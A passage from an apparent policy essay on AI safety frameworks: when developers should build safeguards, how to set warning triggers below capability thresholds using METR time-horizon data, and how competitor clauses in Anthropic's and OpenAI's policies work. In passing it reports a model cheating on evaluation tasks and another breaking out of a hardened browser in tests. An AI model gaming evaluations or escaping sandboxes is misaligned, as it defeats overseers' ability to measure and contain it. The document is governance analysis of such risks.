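Options also have drawbacks. The founder of Federal Express could have leased standard-size planes, but that would have brought restrictive regulation. He instead bought and converted a fleet, nearly went bankrupt within two years, and eventually reshaped the industry. Microsoft bet on a closed online network in the 1990s but monitored subscriber numbers, and rebuilt the service around the internet when open networks won. These cases illustrate the vocabulary, but they don't show that companies that use it do better. The article also counts Kodak's spending of $500 million a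 year on digital photography as a big bet, and Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

A company that leaves a decision for later also needs a way to know when to make it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes a method and tries it on water management in the Rhine delta. Planners first define success, such as no floods and a water shortage no more than once in ten years. They then estimate how long each measure will meet that standard. A measure reaches its "adaptation tipping point" when it no longer meets the standard, and the date when planners expect this to happen is its "sell-by date".

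The date only has to be roughly right, because planners act on what they observe. They track indicators, called signposts, and set a critical value for each, called a trigger. When an indicator reaches its trigger, they take an action they have already specified, which may be a small correction to the plan or a complete reassessment. In the delta, Haasnoot and colleagues estimate that the current plan will last about 30 years and that improving the existing system would add about ten more.

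Some measures rule out others. If the Dutch government keeps the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater reservoir, at its present level and installs big pumps against flooding, it can no longer store extra water by letting the lake rise. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a model's weights gives up almost every later deployment safeguard for that model. A good plan therefore lists the steps to take now to keep later choices open, as well as those worth taking now for their own sake.

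A warning trigger in a safety framework works like a trigger in the Dutch delta study, except that the point at which current safeguards stop being adequate is measured in capability instead of years. The comparison is limited because a rival may speed up when a developer pauses, whereas sea level does not respond to how fast the Dutch build. Delta planners also have decades, while OpenAI had about sixteen months between writing its Critical cyber rule and having to apply it. Haasnoot and colleagues present the delta study as an illustration with many simplifying assumptions, and accept that no short-term test can prove that a planning method works.

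### An invented example

In this invented example, costs are in arbitrary units. A developer's models will reach a capability threshold in month 6 with probability p, and otherwise in month 24. The safeguards take 12 months to build and cost 5. Holding back a model costs 3 a month. If the developer builds the safeguards early and the threshold comes late, it has to rebuild them for another 5 to suit newer models. We assume for now that the developer always keeps its promise to hold the model back until the safeguards are ready.

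If the developer starts now and the threshold comes in month 6, it has to wait another six months, which costs 18 on top of the 5 for the safeguards. It can instead plan to start in month 12, or when the threshold comes if that is sooner. If the threshold does come early, the developer then has to wait the full 12 months, which costs 36.

The table adds an intermediate option, in which the developer spends 1 now on groundwork that is useful in both cases and shortens the remaining work from 12 months to 8.

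| Plan | Cost if the threshold comes in month 6 | Cost if it comes in month 24 | Expected cost | Expected cost at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start in full now | 5 + 18 = 23 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 + 13p | 15.2 |
| Groundwork now, the rest later | 1 + 5 + 24 = 30 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 6 + 24p | 15.6 |
| Wait until month 12 | 5 + 36 = 41 | 5 | 5 + 36p | 19.4 |

Waiting beats a full start only if p is below about 0.22. Starting now wastes 5 if the threshold comes late, while waiting loses 18 if it comes early. The developer should therefore wait only if it thinks a late threshold is more than 3.6 times as likely as an early one.

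The groundwork is cheapest when p is between about 0.08 and 0.36, so a developer that is unsure about timelines can have good reason to prepare without building everything at once. The developer needs to check that the groundwork shortens the remaining work, because all of its value comes from the four months it saves.

If competition raises the developer's monthly loss for late safeguards from 3 to 5, waiting is better than a full start only when p is below about 0.14. In this example, competition makes postponing safeguards less attractive, but only as long as the developer keeps its promise.

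### When the developer is tempted

Now suppose the developer can go ahead without the safeguards, and that doing so costs it 10 in lawsuits, lost customers and its share of the losses from any accident. It does not count harm to everyone else. It finishes the safeguards either way, so their cost is the same whether or not it keeps its promise.

If the developer started preparing early and the threshold comes in month 6, keeping its promise costs 18 and breaking it costs 10. The developer will therefore keep the promise only if a penalty, such as a fine or a lost contract, adds at least 8 to the cost of breaking it. If the developer had waited, keeping the promise would cost 36, so the penalty would have to be at least 26.

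| Plan | Months of delay left at an early threshold | Penalty needed if delay costs 3 a month | Penalty needed if delay costs 5 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in full now | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Groundwork now, the rest later | 8 | 14 | 30 |
| Wait | 12 | 26 | 50 |

Preparation reduces the penalty needed to make the developer keep its promise. Each month of work finished before the threshold lowers that penalty by the amount the developer would lose from a month's delay. An early start therefore helps more when rivals are close, lowering the penalty by 30 instead of 18. With about three months of work left and a loss of 3 for each month of delay, the developer would keep its promise without any penalty.

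Some evidence suggests that rivals increase this temptation. In Gan's race model, halving the effect of a head start on a lab's odds of winning cuts the research share of racing labs from 50% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that opponents' behaviour, position in the race and momentum from the first round all mattered in a short, stylised race. Those findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered, so they need to be replicated before a developer relies on them.

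In the example, a penalty of 8 is enough to make a developer that has already prepared keep its promise, but it may not be enough to make the developer prepare. If p = 0.4 and the penalty is 12, preparing and keeping the promise costs 15.2 on average, while waiting, and breaking the promise if the threshold comes early, costs 13.8. A developer that cares only about its own costs would therefore wait. At this p, the penalty must exceed 15.5 for preparing to cost less. With no penalty, waiting costs less at any p below 1.

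One remedy is to promise the preparation as well as the pause. A developer can commit to start building a safeguard by a set date and with a set budget, which outsiders can check long before the developer reaches the threshold. Keeping that promise costs 5 at the start, when the temptation to break it is still low, and makes the later, more expensive promise to pause easier to keep.

### Promising a level of risk and a date

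The developer in the example knows that its safeguards take 12 months, but when safeguards depend on unfinished research, nobody knows how long they will take. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the race paper, examines what a single lab can promise in that situation. It considers a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline under which no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, which is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Gan treats both as a regulator's rules, but the same calculations would apply to a developer that made the promises voluntarily.

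Gan sets the ceiling at about 4.9% a month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the last model of the takeoff period would have a hazard about 57 times as high, so the lab must halve the hazard nearly six times. If the lab puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's baseline productivity, for a total of 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so the lab has 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the baseline, no plan can keep both promises.

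That calculation is generous, because it leaves no computing power for developing the model. Gan therefore proposes "learn-then-replay". The lab uses all its computing power for safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development research that would have taken 50% of it a year earlier takes only 12.5%. The lab puts the rest into more safety research.

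This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the baseline. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development at baseline productivity. But customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose 13% of the value of five years of services, which looks modest only because full service resumes afterward. A company that depends on revenue could hardly do this alone.

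Better evidence greatly reduces the loss from the promises. If the lab can rule out any productivity below the baseline, it can spend 7.5 months learning and then serve customers while it develops the model. The five-year loss then falls to 4.1%, again with a risk of 8%. Research that measures how well safeguards work can therefore be valuable early preparation, even if it produces no safeguard.

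A lab without such evidence has to give up one of the promises. If it keeps its ceiling on risk, the length of the delay is uncertain. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 12 months at baseline productivity, 25 months at half that level and 52 months at a quarter. If the lab instead fixes how it divides its computing power, it knows the dates but not the risk. One such rule limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and delays the end of takeoff by exactly 12 months. If safety research then achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models.

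An if-then commitment sets the safeguards a model must have but allows its release to be delayed until they are ready. A developer that also promises investors a release date may be unable to keep both commitments.

Gan also tests whether a lab should postpone its safety pause. With the baseline assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier findings lose their value. If productivity triples over the period and half of early knowledge fades, the best start is in month 9.2. The pause then lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 points if it begins at the start of takeoff.

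These numbers are based on the same AI Futures Project judgements as the race paper, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units. Gan models the rival as a fixed deadline, so it cannot respond to what the lab does. Gan also assumes that the lab follows the rule, which leaves out any temptation to break it. The basic constraint needs fewer assumptions. If a safeguard requires a certain amount of knowledge and the lab cannot say how fast it will learn, the lab cannot guarantee both the safeguard and the date.

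### Which approach suits which conditions

A binding promise suits cases where the harm would be irreversible, the developer can already describe the act it must avoid, it expects pressure to distort its judgement later, and others can see whether it complied. If the developer drops the promise once keeping it becomes difficult, the promise was never binding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* called for a reversal of the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Such a change can also reflect something the company has learned, so the reasons and timing matter. A developer can also make the opposite mistake and keep following a promise to the letter after its safeguard has stopped working.

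Early preparation is the better choice when a safeguard takes longer to build than the warning a developer can count on, and when much of the work will stay useful whatever happens. It deserves more money when rivals are close, provided the developer would face real consequences for breaking its promise. A developer can test whether its preparation is working by re-estimating how many months it needs to finish the safeguard. If the estimate hasn't fallen after a year of spending, the preparation has not given the developer the option to act faster later. Courtney and colleagues similarly argue that small investments meant to reserve a company's right to play may only reserve its "right to lose". Repeated rebuilding suggests that the developer started on the details too soon.

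Later adjustment works when the developer will learn something useful while it still has time to build the safeguard, and can reverse whatever it does in the meantime. It is a poor choice if a rival can take a lead the developer can't close during the wait, or if the only way to learn is to start building. The developer should write down what it is waiting to find out, what result would make it act, and the date by which it will decide. It has waited too long if that date passes without a decision, or if a test reaches the agreed result and staff start discussing whether it should count.

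## Placing thresholds and warning margins when timelines are uncertain

A developer that delays building a safeguard has to decide in advance which test result will prompt it to start. To choose that result, it works out how the model could lead to serious harm, picks a measurable proxy for the model's contribution, and sets the warning trigger far enough below the capability threshold to leave time to build the safeguard.

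### From a route to harm to a test

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) works through the first two steps for cyberattacks. It estimates the yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attack does. If an attack has several stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If there are several ways through a stage, such as a phishing email or an unpatched flaw, the attacker needs only one of them to work.

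In one illustration, an attack that takes over a company's network has seven uncertain stages, and the attacker gets through all of them 8.4% of the time. Attackers pass the hardest stage half the time. A model that guaranteed success at that stage would double their overall chances, while one that did the same for a stage they already pass 90% of the time would add less than one percentage point. The developer should therefore test the stages that now hold attackers back. Biology tests mostly miss these stages. Models score near the maximum on questions about planning, but few tests cover the physical access and hands-on skill needed to acquire materials, formulate an agent and deliver it.

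Anterola and colleagues want a test that current models don't already score near the top on, that independent groups have reproduced, and that bears directly on the risk. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, doesn't meet the first condition because models already score about 93%. They prefer a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the UK's AI Security Institute has run on successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps in late 2025, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten runs, which neither Opus model ever did.

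A developer that counted only full completions would have seen 0%, 0%, and then 60%. The average number of steps rose throughout, so it is the better warning trigger, with full completion as the threshold above it.

A broader stand-in is the time horizon, which METR uses to compare models. It measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Developers can't apply a horizon measured on one kind of work to another. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

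### Calculating the warning margin

Suppose a developer has put its capability threshold at tasks of 32 hours, a number chosen here only for illustration. It tests every three months and has a safeguard lead time of five months. In the worst case, a model passes the warning trigger the day after a test. Capability then grows for three months before anyone notices, and for five more while the developer builds the safeguard. The trigger must therefore be eight months of growth below the threshold:

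trigger = threshold ÷ 2^((test interval + safeguard lead time) ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. The last column halves the trigger because a test may show only half of a model's true horizon.

| Doubling time | Doublings in eight months | Warning trigger | Trigger if the test may read half the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 14.5 hours | 7.2 hours |
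| 131 days | 1.9 | 8.8 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 8.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 89 days | 2.7 | 4.8 hours | 2.4 hours |

Shortening the interval between tests by a month lets a developer raise its trigger by as much as shortening the lead time by a month. At a doubling time of four months, a developer that tested monthly instead of every three months could raise its trigger from 8 hours to 11.3. If early preparation had cut the lead time from five months to one, with tests still every three months, the trigger could be 16 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, and the developer should add that time to the interval.

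Capability increases in steps, with each new model, rather than smoothly as the formula assumes. A new model may therefore already be past both the trigger and the threshold. Before each large training run, the developer should assess whether the next model could cross the threshold. It should also test models when it first uses them internally, because by release it will have used up part of its margin.

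### How far off a reading can be

Every factor of two in measurement error uses up one doubling time of warning, and error bars on time horizons have typically spanned a factor of two in each direction. They are this wide mainly because there are few tasks. In March, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the 32-hour threshold in the example is longer than any task in the suite.

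METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the model could have been almost two doublings short of 32 hours or well past it. That range is nearly three doublings, or about eight months of growth if horizons double every 89 days, which is as long as the whole warning margin. METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable on that suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long.

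Different reasonable methods can also put the same model on opposite sides of a trigger. METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours on its full suite and at 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded the tasks whose text is public. If the trigger were 8 hours, a developer would start work on the safeguard only if it used the full-suite result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the gap shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the measurement.

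The choice of success rate matters even more. Opus 4.6's time horizon was 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only a little over an hour at 80%. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only occasional success, so the 50% rate is the safer basis for a misuse threshold. A laboratory that wants to hand over its research to a model would care more about the 80% rate.

METR published newer measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The longer tasks ease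 the measurement ceiling, but the weak results on judgement suggest that a high score on automatically graded work can overstate how close a model is to replacing researchers.

### When forecasts disagree

The doubling times in the table all come from the same research programme. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a doubling time of about seven months, using models since 2019. With a revised task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Some of the change came from the suite, since the estimate for the period since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. That difference alone would move the trigger in the example from 11.5 hours to 8.8.

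A constant doubling time may be a poor description of how AI time horizons grow. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time fitted to models whose time horizons were growing through the easier range will be too short for tasks that take hours.

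Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is advancing. *METR Time Horizons* put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but projected slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks and exaggerate what models do in practice. He finds that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. In thezvi's reading, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a naive extrapolation of the latest evidence from Anthropic puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

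Some recent forecasts proved too slow within months. One group used data up to April 2026 to predict the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then put OpenAI's newest model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with the test nearly saturated.

These disagreements move the projected date of a 32-hour model by almost a year. Counting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would arrive in June 2026 with the 12-hour reading and an 89-day doubling time, or in May 2027 with the 7-hour reading and a seven-month doubling time.

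Setting the trigger too high has different consequences from setting it too low, so a developer can't average the forecasts and put the trigger in the middle. Suppose it picks 14.5 hours, the right trigger for slow growth, but capability doubles every 89 days. The threshold comes about 102 days after the trigger. If the next test falls three months after capability passes the trigger, the developer has around ten days left to build a safeguard that takes five months. If it picks 4.8 hours and growth is slow, it gets 19 months of warning and finishes the safeguard at least 11 months before capability reaches the threshold.

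The costs from the invented example in the previous section give a rough way to choose between triggers. In that example, each month of delay cost 3, and rebuilding a safeguard that was finished too early cost 5. Being nearly five months late would therefore cost about 14. The lower trigger has the lower expected cost if the developer thinks the chance of fast growth is more than about one in four.

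Naam's evidence matters most where causing harm requires slow, messy work with unclear goals. It matters less for hacking, where an attacker learns at once whether an exploit works. The same developer could reasonably assume a short doubling time for cyberattacks and a longer one for laboratory work. It could also publish the formula in its safety framework instead of a fixed trigger, with a rule for re-estimating the doubling time after each test. The trigger would then fall when progress sped up, without anyone having to argue for the change.

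### Acting before the answer is known

When a confidence interval includes the threshold, a developer can wait to act until the whole interval lies above it, or take the precautionary approach and act as soon as the upper end does. If the threshold is 32 hours and the interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, the first rule requires no action and the second requires full safeguards.

Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model gave significant help with chemical or biological weapons, so it applied ASL-3, its name at the time for a stricter set of safeguards, and called the decision provisional. Later that year, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met that threshold. Both companies kept these designations for later models. Anterola and colleagues do not record either company confirming that the first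 model it treated this way had crossed the threshold, so we can't tell whether these were false alarms.

Before any of its models had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could. It first treated a model as High in February 2026.

OpenAI had less warning with Astra. When it said on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical capability, it also restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened the protection of its weights, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)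 still described the evidence as "preliminary."

The Critical designation came on September 1, after 25 days. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better than its predecessor on the new version and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

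Precaution worked here in that OpenAI had stricter controls in place while it was still collecting evidence. But it made its first statement when the model might already have crossed the threshold. With no margin left, it had to interrupt work, including some training, while it strengthened its controls. A warning trigger at a lower capability level could have led it to start strengthening them earlier.

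### What false alarms cost

Safeguards that a model doesn't need still get in the way of its users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to disrupt legitimate work more at launch than it ultimately wants. The restrictions also affect people who defend computer systems, since only a small group of testers could use the advanced capabilities at first.

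The safeguards also helped Astra resist attempts to get around its refusals. In OpenAI's own tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

How sure a developer should be before it acts depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. If a miss does 20 times as much harm, the developer should act once it thinks the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is above about 5%. A company that counted only a tenth of the harm from a miss, because the rest falls on outsiders, would wait until the chance reached 33%. If a framework uses the phrase "cannot rule out" without giving a probability, a developer could interpret it either way.

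A false alarm does less harm at the warning trigger, where the developer only has to start building a safeguard and run more tests, than at the capability threshold, where it restricts customers. It makes sense to accept many false alarms at the trigger and use the time gained to gather better evidence about the threshold. If a company repeatedly restricts its models on weak evidence, its staff and customers will start to take its warnings less seriously.

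### A common minimum for every developer

Two models from April 2026 show how the companies' thresholds differ in practice. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten runs. OpenAI treated the model as High and introduced safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, but Anthropic's policy required nothing in response because it has no cyber threshold. This comparison covers only formal rules, since a company can take precautions that its framework doesn't require.

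Anterola and colleagues also find that the companies use different types of threshold. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model adds, so a model could meet the first without meeting the second. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. In biology, by contrast, the lower thresholds at all three companies describe much the same thing, but they lack a good test.

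The proposed solution is a common minimum in each domain, with a shared way to measure it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

| Domain | Proposed minimum | Can developers use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | The model completes the 32-step attack at a rate above zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (units of text) and a fixed set-up | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Simulations based on expert estimates show a large enough rise in the chance of success, for example a doubling, at the stages that now stop attackers | No, because nobody has produced the estimates |
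| Automated AI research | The company's models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months | Yes |

The cyber rule still lets a single lucky run decide the result. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they choose, one success is enough to meet that requirement. One completion in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Ten runs are also too few to show that a model lacks the capability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all ten about 60% of the time, and a developer would need 45 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success.

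Anterola and colleagues' estimate of harm is less useful for placing the threshold. Starting from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, they estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. But by the same calculation, a model that never completes the 32-step attack would add $49.9 billion, mostly through phishing and other simple crime. Both figures are far above the paper's reference level of $1 billion, so the estimate taken literally would put the threshold far below the one proposed. They base their proposal on the change from no completions to some, and describe most of the estimate's inputs as their own assumptions.

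For AI research, they looked for a rule that all three companies had, in effect, already accepted. Anthropic's doubling in the speed of progress, sustained for a year, yields 12 months of extra progress. OpenAI's fivefold speedup, sustained for "several months", yields the same amount if "several" means three. They chose OpenAI's version because it takes more capability to reach.

They then applied the rule to Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4 a year. That is 2.7 times the trend, well below the rule's minimum of five times. The rule measures only bursts of speed, so a company that progressed at four times the trend for two years would gain six years of extra progress without ever reaching the minimum.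 A limit on accumulated extra progress would cover this case.

### Capability, compute, time or risk

A test result is only one of the things that can set off a duty.

| Type of trigger | What sets it off | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A test result | Closest to what the model can do | Tests saturate or miss abilities |
| Compute | The computing power used in training | Known before training ends | Ignores better methods and heavier use after training |
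| Elapsed time | A date, or the months since the last test | Outsiders can check it easily | Has no direct link to danger |
| Estimated risk | Expected harm above a limit | Takes account of safeguards and of who has access | Depends heavily on assumptions |

Recent evidence weakens the case for relying on compute thresholds. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A trigger based on training compute would have missed this change, and would also miss gains from running a model for longer. In the 32-step attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

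Expiry dates on test results work well as a backstop. If capability doubles every four months, a six-month-old result understates a model's horizon by a factor of 2.8. A developer can therefore treat the model as over the warning trigger when a result expires before anyone has repeated the test.

Of the four, only estimated risk differs between a model offered to the public and the same model behind strict access controls. In the cyber estimates, moving from public to trusted access reduces the added harm from $67.9 billion a year to $0.32 billion. But Anterola and colleagues made up the access figures for illustration, and their two ways of estimating the chance that a network takeover succeeds give 60% and 8.4%. Numbers this uncertain can help a developer decide where to set a capability threshold, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to release a particular model.

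A developer can therefore use a model's planned compute to decide when to schedule extra tests, capability results to trigger the duties, and time limits to catch late tests.

### How thresholds fail in use

Once a test is saturated, developers can't use it to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold. They need a harder test ready before models reach the top of the current one, and building that test takes time, just as building a safeguard does. OpenAI had to build its second set of browser flaws while it was already treating Astra as possibly Critical.

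Vague wording lets a company and its critics read the same evidence differently. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, taken at face value, would cover "many models already", because those models give significant help to the people the threshold describes. The company considered this reading too literal and planned to change the text. It also found the lower threshold too loosely worded to judge with confidence whether a model had passed it.

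Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number, but people still disagree about whether the company has crossed it. METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that includes the threshold of 2. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the question. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish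 defended the redactions as a way to keep a roadmap from other developers, and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

A developer can also wait until it has a model's results before deciding what counts as crossing a threshold. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy did not specify which evaluations would show that a model had passed the weapons thresholds, and left that judgement to the document published with each model. By then the model is ready to release, and the company is under pressure to find that it has crossed no threshold. The proposed cyber minimum has a milder form of this problem, because Anterola and colleagues chose it in July, after seeing which models had completed the attack in April.

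Even when the test is fixed, its result can depend on how the developer chooses to score it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some of its tasks. Metavert lists three results: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR didn't regard any of them as robust. If the warning trigger were 14.5 hours and the threshold 32, the developer wouldn't have to act on the first result, but the second would be more than twice the threshold and the third more than eight times. Before testing a model, the developer has to write down how it will score such runs, along with the budget and the number of attempts.

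## Deciding what the commitment says about competitors

Even if a developer fixes its thresholds and scoring rules in advance, its duties may still depend on what other developers do. The competitor clause specifies how those duties change, and a single framework can set different rules for different safeguards.

| What happens to the duty | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| It holds whatever rivals do | Anthropic's protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons | The developer bears the cost alone and may later rewrite the policy |
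| It lapses if rivals go ahead without it | OpenAI's 2025 provision on adjusting its safeguards | A mistake about a rival lowers standards |
| It begins only if rivals accept it | Anthropic's promise to match rivals that can show they have contained the risk | One holdout can stop it from ever starting |
| It depends on the size of the developer's lead | Anthropic's promise to delay while it is clearly ahead | The lead may run out before the safeguards are ready |

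A commitment with no competitor clause is less firm than it looks, because the developer can still revise it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, says that earlier versions of the company's policy warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. A company that writes the clause at least has to state its terms before it wants to use them. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, takes a similar view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

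### The clauses developers have written

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created or released a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It must first judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

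OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release a dangerous system. The framework itself also covers rivals that have developed one and kept it in-house, where outsiders can see very little of the model or its safeguards.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. This step does not require OpenAI to make a public acknowledgement or to stay ahead of the rival. OpenAI's legal-compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has no competitor clause. It requires OpenAI to add safeguards or hold the model back if the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI may drop the clause from its voluntary framework in the rewrite it announced in August 2026.

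Anthropic's clause has changed more. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, traces its early history. In 2023, the company would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

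In Appendix A of Version 3.4, published in July 2026, Anthropic lists the situations in which competitors' conduct creates a duty. Previously, it started with a full set of duties that competitors' conduct could relax.

The clause on leads applies when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection and delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar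 cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here refers to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research, so neither duty to delay covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone build a weapon. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic instead promises to keep its current protections or stronger ones, whatever rivals do.

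The two duties to delay also leave a gap. Suppose Anthropic is level with two other developers, and one of them has poor safeguards. Anthropic isn't in the lead, and it can't show that all its competitors have contained the risk, so neither duty applies. This is probably the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that only expresses an attitude, so it would be hard to hold the company to it.

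Where the lead clause does apply, the duty to delay is easier to end than to start. Anthropic has to delay only if there is clear evidence that it is alone at the front, but it can stop once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. It doesn't say how many months count as significant. The duty also lasts no longer than the lead. A developer that is four months ahead and needs twelve months to build its safeguards would delay for four months and could then proceed with eight months of work unfinished. The duty still requires more than self-interest would, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm with a long lead does better to keep it than to spend it on safety.

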